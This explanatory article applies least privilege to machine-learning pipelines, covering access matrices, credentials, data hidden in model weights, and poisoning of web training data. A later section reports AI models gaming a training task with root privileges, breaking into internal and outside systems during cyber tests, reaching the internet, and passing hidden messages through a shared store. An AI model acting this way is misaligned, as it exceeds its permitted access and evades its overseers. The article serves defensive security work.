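# Least privilege and access control for machine-learning training pipelines and general-purpose models

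## Access control and the training pipeline: the basic ideas

Least privilege is the computer security rule that every person and program should have only the access their task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. It is part of access control, the area of security that determines who may do what with stored information. The rule dates from the era of shared mainframes, and modern operating systems still apply it. For instance, a phone app can usually read and write its own files but no others.

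Least privilege is hard to apply to machine learning. A company that trains a model gathers files it used to guard separately, runs them through a chain of programs, and ends up with one large file of numbers that many people then query. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, observe that deployed language models almost never follow least privilege, because a single access point serves every user and every request. They attribute this to the lack of a definition of "access" inside a model, where its meaning is much less clear to security engineers than it is for a file.

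### Subjects, objects and privileges

In security, a subject is a person or program that acts, and an object is what it acts on. Consider a small accountancy office with a receptionist, a payroll clerk and a partner who owns the firm. Its server holds a staff calendar, a folder of client letters and a payroll spreadsheet, and a backup program copies them all to another disk at night. The clerk and the backup program are both subjects, and the spreadsheet is an object.

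A privilege is permission for a named subject to perform a named action on a named object. For example, a clerk may have permission to edit the payroll spreadsheet. The action matters as much as the subject and object. A backup program needs to read the spreadsheet but not change it, so it should have permission to read but not to write.

The standard wording of least privilege comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which states that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage, since an accident or error can affect only what that program or user has access to. They also wanted to make auditing easier. If only one clerk's account can write to the payroll, an unexplained salary change can be traced to that account without checking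 several others.

Two more of their eight design principles matter for what follows. The first, fail-safe defaults, means that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If the partner forgets to give the clerk access, the clerk complains that morning. If the office instead keeps a list of people to shut out, and the partner forgets to add the receptionist, nobody complains and the receptionist keeps access. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the physical example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter through and insiders may use only in an emergency.

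Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. These checks add overhead, so designers like to reuse the result of an earlier check. Saltzer and Schroeder advised being suspicious of this shortcut, because the earlier result may be out of date if someone's authority has changed. They presented all eight of their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed more carefully.

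### Lists, roles and labels

The usual way to record privileges is an access control list (ACL), which is attached to an object and lists who may do what with it. The payroll spreadsheet's ACL might have three entries: the clerk may read and write, the partner may read, and the backup program may read. The receptionist has no access because the list has no entry for them.

In Multics, an influential early time-sharing system, each segment (roughly, a file) had a list of access modes for users and groups of users, according to Multicians' *multics data security*. The system stored that list in the directory containing the segment, and stored the directory's own list one level up. Anyone who controlled a high-level directory could therefore rewrite the lists below it, one level at a time, and gain access to anything under that directory.

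Saltzer and Schroeder framed the general problem as a question, "Is there any way that O'Hara could access file X?" Answering it takes more than checking whether O'Hara is on the file's access control list (ACL), because he may be able to change the list, or change who can change it. For example, a receptionist who also administers the office server can access the payroll spreadsheet regardless of what its ACL contains.

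Lists are also tedious to maintain when staff come and go. Under role-based access control, an administrator attaches privileges to a role, such as payroll clerk, and then assigns people to roles. When the clerk leaves, the administrator assigns the role to the successor, and nobody has to edit the spreadsheet's list. This suits least privilege well, because a subject's job should determine what it may access. But roles are coarse. A colleague who covers for the clerk for a day, to answer a single query about a payslip, gets every privilege attached to the role.

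Separation of duties divides a process that is too risky for any one role, so that no single person or program can complete it. For example, the clerk prepares the monthly salary payments and the partner releases them, so one careless or dishonest employee cannot empty the account. Saltzer and Schroeder described the underlying mechanism as a lock with two keys held by different people, like the lock on a bank's safe-deposit box.

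None of this controls what happens to information after somebody has read it. The clerk may read the payroll and write to the staff calendar, so no ACL stops her from pasting the partner's salary into the calendar, where the receptionist will see it. David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula addressed this problem in a 1973 model that formalised the US Defense Department's rules for classified information. The model depends on two kinds of label. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, a clearance level expresses how far the authorities trust a person, a computer or a room, and a classification level expresses how sensitive a piece of information is.

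Say the office adopts three levels, open, internal and confidential. The calendar is open, the client letters are internal and the payroll is confidential. The Bell–LaPadula model then adds two rules on top of the ordinary permissions:

- No reading up: a subject may not read an object above its own level. The receptionist, cleared for internal material, cannot open the payroll.
- No writing down: a subject may not write to an object below its own level. The clerk, while working at the confidential level, cannot write to the calendar.

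The ban on writing down applies even when the clerk is trustworthy and the calendar is harmless, because programs are subjects too. A malicious macro in the spreadsheet runs with the clerk's access, and the rule stops it from copying salaries to somewhere the receptionist can read. Bell and LaPadula also proved that if a system starts in a secure state, and every permitted step leads from one secure state to another, it never reaches an insecure one.

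The proof covers only secrecy, and only within the model. Offices also have to publish some information that began as confidential, such as the total wage bill in the annual accounts. The model therefore exempts "trusted subjects" from the ban on writing down, but somebody has to establish that they deserve the trust.

There remains the matter of how to label a new file. An earlier system had a neat answer. In 1969 Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, described software for government and military sites that kept a running record for each job, meaning a user's session and the programs in it. Every time the job opened a file, the system updated the record:

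*H*(*e*) = max( *H*(*e* − 1), *L*(*f*) )

Here *e* counts the files opened so far, *f* is the file just opened, *L*(*f*) is its level, and *H* is the highest level of any file the job has opened. The system also kept a set of compartments, which are labels for special categories of material such as cryptography, and added each opened file's compartments to it. It gave any new file the current value of *H* and the whole set. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that bathwater leaves on a tub.

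So a derived file takes the highest label of its sources. If the clerk opens the calendar and the payroll to write a report on the cost of sick leave, the report is confidential. If she then types up a lunch menu in the same session, the menu is also confidential, though it contains no salaries, because the label depends on what the job has opened, not on what the new file contains. Over time, an office that relied on this rule would give much of its paperwork a higher label than it needs.

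### From raw data to weights

Suppose the office wants a program that drafts replies to client letters. It needs a training pipeline, the chain of steps from collecting data through training and evaluation to release. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, splits a generic system into nine components and illustrates them with Google's neural translation system. The office's system would have the same components.

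| Component | In the office | In Google's translation system |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | The folder of old letters and replies | Internal datasets, Wikipedia articles, news sites |
| Dataset assembly | Pairing each letter with its reply | Pairing sentences in two languages |
| Datasets | Pairs for training and pairs held back for testing | A training set and a test set |
| Learning algorithm | The program that adjusts the model | A network that encodes one language and decodes into the other |
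| Evaluation | Scoring drafts on the held-back letters | An automatic score for translation quality |
| Inputs | A new letter | A sentence to translate |
| Model | The numbers that training produced | Millions of learned parameters |
| Inference algorithm | The program that runs the model on a letter | The service behind Google Translate |
| Outputs | A draft reply | The translated sentence |

The numbers in the model are its weights. In a typical training run, the learning algorithm takes an old letter, has the model produce a reply, measures how far that reply is from the one the staff sent, and shifts the weights slightly to narrow the gap. It repeats this many times. Long runs crash, and later versions sometimes turn out worse than earlier ones, so engineers save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights taken during or after training. Each checkpoint also needs access control.

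A small office is unlikely to train a model from scratch. It would instead fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on a smaller, more specific dataset, in this case the office's own correspondence. This is much cheaper, but the office also inherits any flaws in the base model, including any hidden behaviour that an attacker planted there.

The office needs generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs that were not in the training data, because it already has replies to the old letters. The held-back letters are there to measure this, since a model can score perfectly on its training set by memorising it and still fail on new letters. Engineers call this overfitting, and McGraw and colleagues say that overfit models are particularly easy to attack.

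In access-control terms, the letters and the weights are objects and the training job is a subject. The model is an object when somebody copies its file, and it becomes part of a subject when the office connects it to email and lets it open folders.

### Carrying the principle over

Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, asked what each of the 1975 principles would mean for a learning system. He credited Martín Abadi with a similar analysis from 2017. For least privilege, he suggested that the company running a model need not see its customers' data, because homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on data without decrypting it, could keep both the query and the answer readable only by the customer. He also suggested that a system could lose access to its training data once training is over.

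Papernot's reading of fail-safe defaults shows how badly an ordinary classifier fits the idea. He imagined an insurer's model that sorts people into high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes, or low risk. Given the records of a patient who is merely short-sighted, the model must still assign one of the three labels, because it has no way to withhold an answer. Papernot proposed withholding answers in which the model has low confidence, but acknowledged that an attacker could adapt to whatever threshold the designer chose.

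Complete mediation requires a guard that examines every request to the model and identifies who sent it. This is difficult for many services that rely on machine learning, including search engines, because they barely identify their users.

McGraw and colleagues turned Papernot's remark about training data into a working rule that access should depend on the lifecycle phase. The system may read large amounts of sensitive material during training, but it should lose that access afterwards unless it keeps learning in use. Users need neither the training data nor the test data, and often need only to send inputs and receive outputs. In the office, the training job could read the letters folder during the run, and the receptionist would get a box to paste a letter into.

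The rule takes little effort and removes a real risk, since a job that no longer has access to the letters cannot leak them if somebody hijacks it later. But it protects only the folder, which is no longer the only place that holds the letters. McGraw and colleagues warn that training builds the data into the model, and that carefully chosen queries can sometimes extract sensitive details. They also assert, without a proof, that a useful model trained on sensitive data must reveal something about that data. (Theorists have since proved a result about a different leak, in which a model's internal representation of an input reveals other facts about that input.) As a second line of defence, McGraw and colleagues suggest removing the most sensitive details before training. For the office, that would mean removing clients' names and tax numbers from the letters, which helps only to the extent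 that somebody can tell in advance which details are sensitive.

It is often hard to know in advance which inputs a machine-learning system should accept or which actions it should be allowed to take. Papernot noted that verifying a system means covering every valid input, but in machine learning that set is "often poorly defined", and finding out what belongs in it is part of the reason for using machine learning. Now that models operate tools, the same problem applies to their actions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that when a user gives an agent (a model that can take actions through software) a task in plain language, no developer writes the access policy, and the user may know nothing about security. Such agents typically have the same access to all their tools, whether or not the task requires them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI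 Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends limiting an agent's permissions to its current task, adjusting them as the task changes, and requiring explicit authorisation for anything more. This applies least privilege over shorter periods, but a person or program still has to work out what each task requires.

Administrators grant privileges by listing in advance which subject may do what to which object, but developers build general models to handle cases that nobody listed.

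## Setting permissions for people and training jobs

An access matrix is a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object, and a cell for what that subject may do to that object. Each column is the access control list for one object. Drawing up the table is a good way to start applying least privilege to a training pipeline, because the administrator has to decide about every combination, including easily overlooked ones such as whether a labeller needs the training code.

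Suppose a software firm takes over the accountancy office's reply-drafting program and builds it for many offices, with different staff for each step. Data engineers import old letters and replies (the raw data), remove clients' names, and pair each letter with its reply to make a curated dataset. Labellers mark which replies are good. A researcher writes the training code. A training job runs that code and saves checkpoints, and an evaluation job scores the checkpoints on held-back letters. A release approver picks the checkpoint that customers will get, and a serving job runs it for the end users. With eight subjects, six objects and only two rights, read and write, there are 8 × 6 × 2 = 96 possible grants.

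### Filling in the matrix

Under fail-safe defaults, the administrator starts with 96 refusals and adds a grant only where a subject cannot do its work without it.

| | Raw data | Curated dataset | Training code | Checkpoint | Evaluation set | Released model | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data engineer | read, write | read, write | – | – | read, write | – | 6 |
| Labeller | – | read, write | – | – | – | – | 2 |
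| Researcher | – | – | read, write | read | – | – | 3 |
| Training job | – | read | read | read, write | – | – | 4 |
| Evaluation job | – | – | – | read | read | – | 2 |
| Release approver | – | – | – | read | – | write | 2 |
| Serving job | – | – | – | – | – | read | 1 |
| End user | – | – | – | – | – | – | 0 |

The firm needs 20 of the 96 grants, 13 to read and 7 to write. Another administrator could reasonably reach a slightly different number, because several cells depend on how the firm works.

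The researcher has no access to the curated dataset because the letters are the most sensitive thing the firm holds, and a researcher can do much of the work with invented examples. The researcher will probably object, with some reason, since it is hard to tell why a model drafts bad replies without seeing the replies it learned from. If invented examples prove unworkable, the firm can grant read access for one investigation and then withdraw it. The researcher also has no access to the evaluation set, because a researcher who can see the held-back letters may tune the code to them, perhaps without meaning to, and the score then stops measuring generalisation.

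Some permissions are necessary but too broad. The data engineer has to add letters to the raw data, but write permission usually also allows overwriting existing letters. The labeller needs to attach a mark to each pair but has no reason to change the letter itself. Anyone who can alter training data can influence the model, so the firm should let people add data without changing what is already there wherever its storage system can separate the two, as many can.

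The training job needs to read checkpoints as well as write them because long runs crash and have to resume. The approver reads a checkpoint to copy it into the release. The firm could remove the approver's read access by having the approver sign a fingerprint of the file (a short code computed from its contents) and having a small program do the copying. That program would become a ninth subject. The end user needs no grants because they send a letter to the serving job and get a draft back. If the firm published the weights for download, every end user would gain read access to the released model.

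The researcher's access to training code is harder to define than it looks in the table, because a company has many projects and "training code" may cover all of them. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that OpenAI kept much of its code in one shared repository, where staff could read technical details of projects unrelated to their work. OpenAI replied that separate systems with restricted access protect its most sensitive projects, and that the repository does not contain the weights of its models. Engineers like shared repositories because they can reuse and repair each other's code, but sharing is now riskier because an AI agent can quickly search a huge repository for whoever controls the account.

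The finished table also establishes separation of duties at the firm. No row includes write access to both the training code and the released model, so it takes both a researcher and an approver to release a model trained with new code to customers.

### A separate, temporary account for each job

The matrix has three rows for jobs, but the firm can enforce them only if its systems can tell the jobs apart. Each job therefore needs its own service identity, the account that an automated job runs under and that its permissions are attached to.

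The three jobs need 7 grants in total if each has its own account. If they shared one account, it would need six grants: reading the dataset, the code, the checkpoints, the evaluation set and the released model, and writing checkpoints. Each job would then hold all six, for a total of 18. The training job could read the test letters, and the serving job, which takes input from strangers, could read the training letters and overwrite checkpoints.

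Running the training job under the researcher's own account is even easier, but the job has to read the curated dataset, so the researcher's account must be able to read it too. This implicitly reverses the decision in the previous step to deny the researcher that access.

Permissions should also end when the job does. When a training run starts, the scheduler (the program that starts jobs) requests a credential from an identity service. A credential is a secret string that identifies the caller to other systems. This one identifies the run, covers only its four grants, and expires after, say, an hour. The storage system checks it on every request. The scheduler renews it until the run finishes or crashes, so a copy that somebody finds the next day won't work.

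An expiring credential compromises on complete mediation. It stores an earlier access decision, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted, but the expiry time limits how out of date that decision can become. Expiry does little against an attacker who controls a running job, because the scheduler will keep renewing the credential. The scheduler also becomes very powerful, since it can obtain credentials for every job, and it does not appear in the matrix.

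Without these limits, a link meant to share one collection of files can expose a whole storage account, as happened at Microsoft. In September 2023 the security company Wiz disclosed that Microsoft's AI researchers had published such a link in a public code repository so that other people could download models and training data. The link contained a token for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, that gave anyone who had the link access to the entire account, about 38 terabytes, including backups of two employees' computers. The public needed only read access, but the token also allowed writing, and it was not due to expire until 2051. Azure kept no list of such tokens, so an administrator who reviewed the account's permissions would not have found it.

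Long-lived credentials also turn up in less public places. In *Becoming the trainer*, Hawkins describes attacks on training systems that he and his colleagues at IBM X-Force Red carried out to test clients' defences. In one, a data scientist's notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) contained a password in plain text for the server that tracked the company's models. Hawkins also reports that cloud machines that run training code often hold credentials for other systems, including company-wide data stores, in their environment variables, settings that any program on the machine can usually read.

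He advises keeping credentials in a dedicated secret store, putting expiry dates on personal access tokens, and giving people a separate account for training systems. Microsoft gives similar advice to users of its machine-learning service and also recommends just-in-time access for privileged staff, which gives them extra rights only when they need them.

### Pipeline steps are not security boundaries

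Data assembly, training and evaluation may be three functions in one program, sharing an account, memory and disk, even though diagrams of training pipelines show them as separate boxes. Nothing then stops the training step from opening the evaluation set. A boundary exists only where something outside the step's control can refuse a request, such as a storage system that checks accounts or a firewall whose rules the job cannot edit.

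In another of Hawkins's attacks, his team found a token for a client's code repository on a shared drive. The token gave no direct access to the training machines, but the pipeline automatically fetched new code from the repository and ran it. By changing the code, the team took control of a training machine and could see the credentials stored there. In terms of the matrix, anyone who could write to the training code effectively had all the training job's grants.

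Cloud services make this worse when their ready-made permissions cover a whole service instead of one project. Amazon offers ready-made policies for SageMaker, its machine-learning service, and for its file storage. With the full-access SageMaker policy, Hawkins could change what an existing notebook machine ran at startup, and so take control of it. Two read-only policies, one for SageMaker and one for storage, were enough to copy a company's registered models and so steal their weights, though an administrator might grant read-only access without much thought.

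Default settings can also be too broad. In May 2025 the security company Aqua reported that SageMaker's standard set-up created a role with full access to the customer's storage, including files unrelated to machine learning. Amazon later narrowed its defaults. Microsoft says the connection points of an Azure Machine Learning workspace are public by default. It recommends closing them and separating the parts of the system, so that an intruder in one part does not automatically gain access to the rest.

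The same guidance advises customers to use built-in roles where possible and custom roles if needed. Built-in roles save work and avoid some mistakes, since few administrators can write a correct policy for several cloud services from scratch. But a built-in role has to cover whatever any customer's job might use, so it may grant permissions the firm's evaluation job doesn't need. A reasonable compromise is to start from a built-in role, log which permissions the job uses over several runs, and remove the others. Those runs should include at least one crash and restart, so that the log shows the job needs to read checkpoints.

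Least privilege applies to network access as well as to files. A training job with a local copy of its dataset and code rarely needs to contact the internet, so the firm can block all outgoing connections except the few that the job needs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made this change to its computing clusters, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The company also reduced the number of people and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights or customer data, required internal services to verify each other's identity, and retired some shared services.

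Even an isolated job usually needs a few supporting services, for instance to install software packages or record logs. Each service is both an object that the job can use and a subject with its own permissions. If the log server can reach the internet and the job can make it act on the job's behalf, the job's real access is wider than its own list of permissions. The administrator should add these services to the matrix as both rows and columns, which makes it much larger and harder to check.

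### How data can leave inside the weights

A firm could follow all of this advice and still lose its data through permissions that the training job needs. The job must be able to read the curated dataset and write a checkpoint, and no cell in the matrix controls what it puts in the checkpoint.

Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017), in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, tested how much a hostile training program could smuggle out this way. They assumed that a customer runs somebody else's training code on private data in a secure system. The code's author cannot see the data or watch the run, the code has no network connection, and the system erases everything except the model afterwards. The customer checks the model's accuracy on test data and, if satisfied, either publishes the weights or lets people query the model. The code's author then tries to recover the training data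 from the model.

The simplest of their attacks hides training data in the lowest bits of a model's weights, which hardly affect its predictions. The hostile code trains a normal model, then overwrites the lowest bits of each 32-bit weight with compressed, encrypted training data. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics had 2.6 million weights, so overwriting 22 bits of each gave about 57 million bits of hidden storage, enough for 70% of the training set. In one version of the attack, test accuracy was 80.60%, compared with 80.58% without the attack.

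A suspicious customer could erase this hidden data by rounding the weights. Song and colleagues' other attacks on the weights hide data during training, in features that rounding leaves alone. Training normally minimises the model's average error plus a penalty that discourages needlessly complicated models:

Ω(*θ*) + (1/*n*) Σ *L*(*y*ᵢ, *f*(*x*ᵢ, *θ*))

Here *θ* is the set of weights, *n* is the number of training examples, *L* measures the error on one example, and Ω is the penalty. The hostile code adds a penalty of its own:

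*P*(*θ*, *s*) = (*λ*/*ℓ*) Σ |max(0, −*θ*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)|

Each *s*ᵢ is one secret bit, written as +1 or −1, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when a weight has the same sign as its secret bit and otherwise grows with the size of the weight, so training pushes the weight towards the right sign. Afterwards the attacker reads off the signs. This recovered photographs from a model that classified faces as male or female, with an average error of 0.15 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255 and no loss of accuracy in the model. A customer reading the code would see an extra term that looks much like commonly used penalties.

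In the last attack, the attacker doesn't need access to the weights. The hostile code uses a standard training algorithm and only adds made-up images to the training data, which programmers often do for good reasons. It labels each made-up image "male" or "female" to encode one secret bit, and the model memorises these labels. The attacker later regenerates the same images, submits them as queries, and reads one bit from each answer. A photograph of 50 × 50 pixels, with four bits for each pixel, takes 10,000 queries. Using 170,000 made-up images, Song and colleagues recovered 17 recognisable faces, and accuracy dropped by half a percentage point.

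The attacks had limits. When the model had to recognise 530 people, adding 110,000 made-up images lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, which a careful customer might notice. Smaller models also memorised fewer of the made-up images, while doing about as well on their real task. That is a security reason to keep a model's capacity in proportion to its purpose, as *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), recommends. Modern language models have much more capacity. One with 7 billion weights could in principle hold 875 megabytes in the signs of its weights alone, although Song and colleagues tested nothing close to that size.

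Their experiments used code written to steal data, so they don't measure how much an honest training run leaks. Permissions should still be planned for the hostile case, which undermines the most careful decision in the matrix, that the researcher is not allowed to read the curated dataset. The researcher writes the code that the training job runs, the job reads the dataset and writes a checkpoint, and the researcher is allowed to read the checkpoint. The administrator therefore has to answer yes when asked whether there is any way the researcher could access the letters.

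By the same reasoning, information can pass from one object in the table to another whenever some subject may read the first and write the second. Data engineers can carry it from the raw data to the curated dataset, the training job from there to a checkpoint, and the approver from the checkpoint to the released model. If every subject passed on everything it could, the 13 read grants would give as much access as 32. The serving job, which may read only one object, could receive the contents of all six.

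Most of those 32 routes would need several people to misbehave, or several programs to go wrong, so the firm should concentrate on the short ones. It can require a second person to review every change to the training code, including the outside libraries it uses. It can also take away the researcher's access to checkpoints and have the evaluation job run experiments for the researcher. This would slow a thief down a great deal, but the results of the experiments would still reveal some information about the model. If neither measure is practical, the firm should treat anyone who can both change the code and read the weights as someone who can read the data, and vet them accordingly.

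### When the model itself is a subject

In the training described so far, people write the program that opens files, and training only adjusts the model. In reinforcement learning with tools, the model gets a task and issues commands, such as to open a file or run a program, which software carries out. A scoring program rates the result, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model issues commands, it is now a subject, with the permissions of whatever account carries them out.

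The matrix therefore needs a ninth row for the model in training, and the administrator should not copy this row from the training job's. The training job has to write checkpoints, but a model that could write its own checkpoint could change itself without earning a score. The scoring program needs the answers, but the model must not have access to them. The model needs only a temporary workspace with the tools and files for one task, and no access to any of the six objects in the table.

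Excess permissions are more dangerous in training jobs than elsewhere, because training searches for behaviour that scores well, whether or not the designers intended it. OpenAI gives an example in its August 2026 technical report on a July security incident. During training, a model had to make a post on a test website show a particular update time, which the site offered no way to set. The model found that its browser was running with root privileges, which give full control of the machine, and used them to change the time. It received a positive reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI also found that this kind of probing became more frequent over part of one training run.

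A browser does not need root privileges to edit a post, so ordinary least privilege would have prevented this. The task was also flawed, because it required something that the intended permissions did not allow and left the model to look for other ways to do it. In the cybersecurity test at the centre of the July incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that models discussed on an unauthorised message board. Whoever sets the permissions should therefore check that each task is possible within them, as Anthropic now asks its outside testers to do.

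In the July incident, OpenAI's models gained access to parts of its internal research systems and to systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack computers and had deliberately turned off some safeguards. Its report describes several weaknesses in permissions, including a credential for an internal store of software packages that many training and test jobs shared by design. The jobs only needed to read from the store to install packages, but the credential also let them write files, which the models used to leave each other messages. This required no security flaw, because any two jobs that can read and write files in the same place can communicate through it.

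OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on July 5 and 6, after discovering that models had gained administrator rights over the package store. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7, and the intrusion at Hugging Face followed between July 11 and 13, so withdrawing one excessive permission was not enough to prevent it. The models also used previously unknown software flaws. Careful permissions do not remove such flaws, but they can reduce what an intruder gains from them. Outside OpenAI, the models found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, which gave write access to the accounts and would not have worked if they had expired.

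OpenAI concluded that least privilege remains as vital as ever, but that no organisation should rely on a single control. Among other changes, it added separate layers of network restrictions and took steps to prevent jobs from altering their own network limits. It also began setting requirements by type of work, with the strictest for anything involving cybersecurity or its Astra models, and kept many jobs paused until they complied.

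Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during tests in an outside company's environment and had then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* puts the number of affected runs at six out of the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but someone had left the connection open by mistake, so no system enforced that restriction.

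Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, to verify the block before every evaluation, and to keep the keys for the model's own service outside the environment where the model works. Prompts should tell the model what it must not do instead of making claims about what is possible. Such instructions are useful, but the model can ignore them, and an access control has to work even when the model doesn't comply.

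By October, OpenAI had decided that the most capable models in training should have no internet access. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an "offline world" built for the purpose. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that models can still use browsers and run code, but they see stored copies of web pages and may communicate only with authorised agents. This applies least privilege fairly literally, since a model learning to use a browser needs web pages to practise on, but they don't have to be live.

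Earlier, OpenAI had tried keeping a small number of connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that when OpenAI set AI agents to attack its own environment, they found vulnerabilities that gave limited internet access in almost every one of these services. Every connection had a legitimate purpose, so an administrator filling in a matrix, who decides each cell by whether the subject needs the access, would probably have approved them all. With capable models, the administrator also has to consider what the subject could do with a permission it needs.

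### What official guidance covers

Official guidance consistently supports least privilege but leaves readers to decide most of the individual permissions. The most general version is in SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which requires least privilege for users and for processes that act on their behalf. That wording covers a training job well, but it is a poorer fit for a model in training, which may do things that no user asked for.

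*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends role-based access control and least privilege for model repositories and training environments. It also recommends isolating the training environment from other systems and checking code and test data for tampering. The guide lists the threats each control is meant to reduce. For the evaluation stage, these threats are attacks on the model and its surroundings, such as malicious inputs, and do not include a model misusing its own access.

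The NCSC's principles give people context for judging their own risks, and the NCSC states that they are not a checklist. In a table at the front, it directs senior managers and IT security staff to the principle on securing infrastructure, but not the people who build the models. This is risky because much of a training job's access depends on who can change its code. The NCSC also leaves out reinforcement learning because of its "unique development workflow", and warns that it may need further security measures. The 2026 incidents support that warning, and for now the most detailed advice on permissions for a model in training comes from the companies that had those incidents.

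## Controlling who can read and who can influence training data

In the access matrix, a subject could hold read and write rights over the training data. Read access affects confidentiality, because anyone who has it can disclose the clients' letters, while write access affects integrity, because changing the letters can change how the model behaves. A firm can control both reasonably well for data it collected itself. It has much less control over who can write the data when it comes from the public web, as most of the text used to train general-purpose models does.

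### Restricting what people can read

Machine-learning developers need real data during development, while other software developers can usually test on invented records and use real ones only in the finished product. OWASP's *Development-time threats*, a guide from a community of software-security specialists, therefore recommends storing training data in separate areas that only people who work directly with the data can access.

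Permissions can cover less than a whole dataset. Suppose the firm that builds the reply-drafting program keeps 100,000 letters in a table, 5,000 from each of 20 offices. The table has one row per letter and eight columns: office, date, client's name, tax number, subject, letter, reply, and the labeller's mark. A labeller who handles two offices needs only the last four columns of those offices' rows. Row- and column-level permissions can limit the labeller to those 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 cells, which are 5% of the table's 800,000.

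The names and tax numbers also appear in the text of the letters, which column permissions don't cover. Masking replaces them with placeholders. The firm can mask only the copy that staff see, or it can also mask the copy used to train the model, which prevents the model from memorising those details. Using the same placeholder for all clients hides which letters came from the same person. Giving each client a consistent code keeps that link, but it also lets a curious reader piece together a client's affairs.

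Masking makes some errors harder to trace. If the model keeps addressing Dr Maria Santos Silva as Mr Silva, the cause may be a pattern in the old replies, which a researcher who sees only placeholders can't find.

A stricter arrangement lets researchers train on letters they never see. They submit code to a secure environment, which runs it and returns only scores. The environment has to withhold the weights because malicious code can hide letters in them, as Song and colleagues showed. OWASP also suggests confidential computing, which hides the data from model engineers even while the training job is using it.

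Debugging suffers more here. Say an import program is off by one row and pairs all 5,000 letters from one office with the wrong replies. Anybody who read ten of those pairs would notice, but a researcher who sees only an average score would find the model slightly worse than expected, which could have dozens of causes. The firm can make up for some of this lost visibility by reporting scores for each office, running automatic checks, or having a data custodian look at records on the researcher's behalf. But automatic checks find only the errors that somebody anticipated, and going through a custodian is slow.

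The letters could also stay at the offices. In federated learning, a central server sends the model to each office, the office trains it on its own letters, and the server combines the updated models. According to OWASP, this lowers the risk of all the data leaking but raises the risk of some of it leaking, and a dishonest server may be able to reconstruct letters from the updates. Each office can also influence the model with data nobody else can inspect. Any restriction on reading has this side effect to some degree, because people can't notice tampering in data they can't see.

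### Why a list of permitted writers fails

Poisoning means altering training data to change the resulting model. One common aim is a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an odd phrase. Within the firm, only data engineers and labellers can write to the data, so an access control list works. The firm can also log their changes and investigate unusual ones.

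But the firm fine-tunes a base model. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, that model's developer trained it on pages from across the web. Those pages have millions of authors, none of whom the developer authorised. The developer can't list them because it doesn't know who most of them are. If it accepted only authors it knows, the model would lose much of the breadth that made the web worth using.

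Approving websites instead of people still lets attackers influence training data, as Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Publishers of large image datasets often distributed a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloaded the images separately. Some of the domain names on these lists had expired, so anyone could buy them and serve different images to later users. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would buy control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images.

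Researchers bought some expired domains that image datasets still linked to, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the total, in their own copy of the data and trained a model on it. The model mislabelled the targeted image 60% of the time. In access-control terms, the dataset publishers had checked each address once and relied on that check for years, a shortcut that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

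Carlini and colleagues' other attack used Wikipedia. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and these snapshots copied articles in a predictable order. An edit made just before an article was copied would stay in the snapshot even if a volunteer removed it soon after. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles this way, ignoring obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit. They did not edit any articles themselves, and they found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack.

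Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern dataset, however. It makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open collection, according to Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They looked at comment sections, where strangers can write on pages that belong to somebody else. In a sample of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. Simulated comments survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of those got past the filters that remove poor-quality pages. Multiplying the three gives the chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the training data:

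0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

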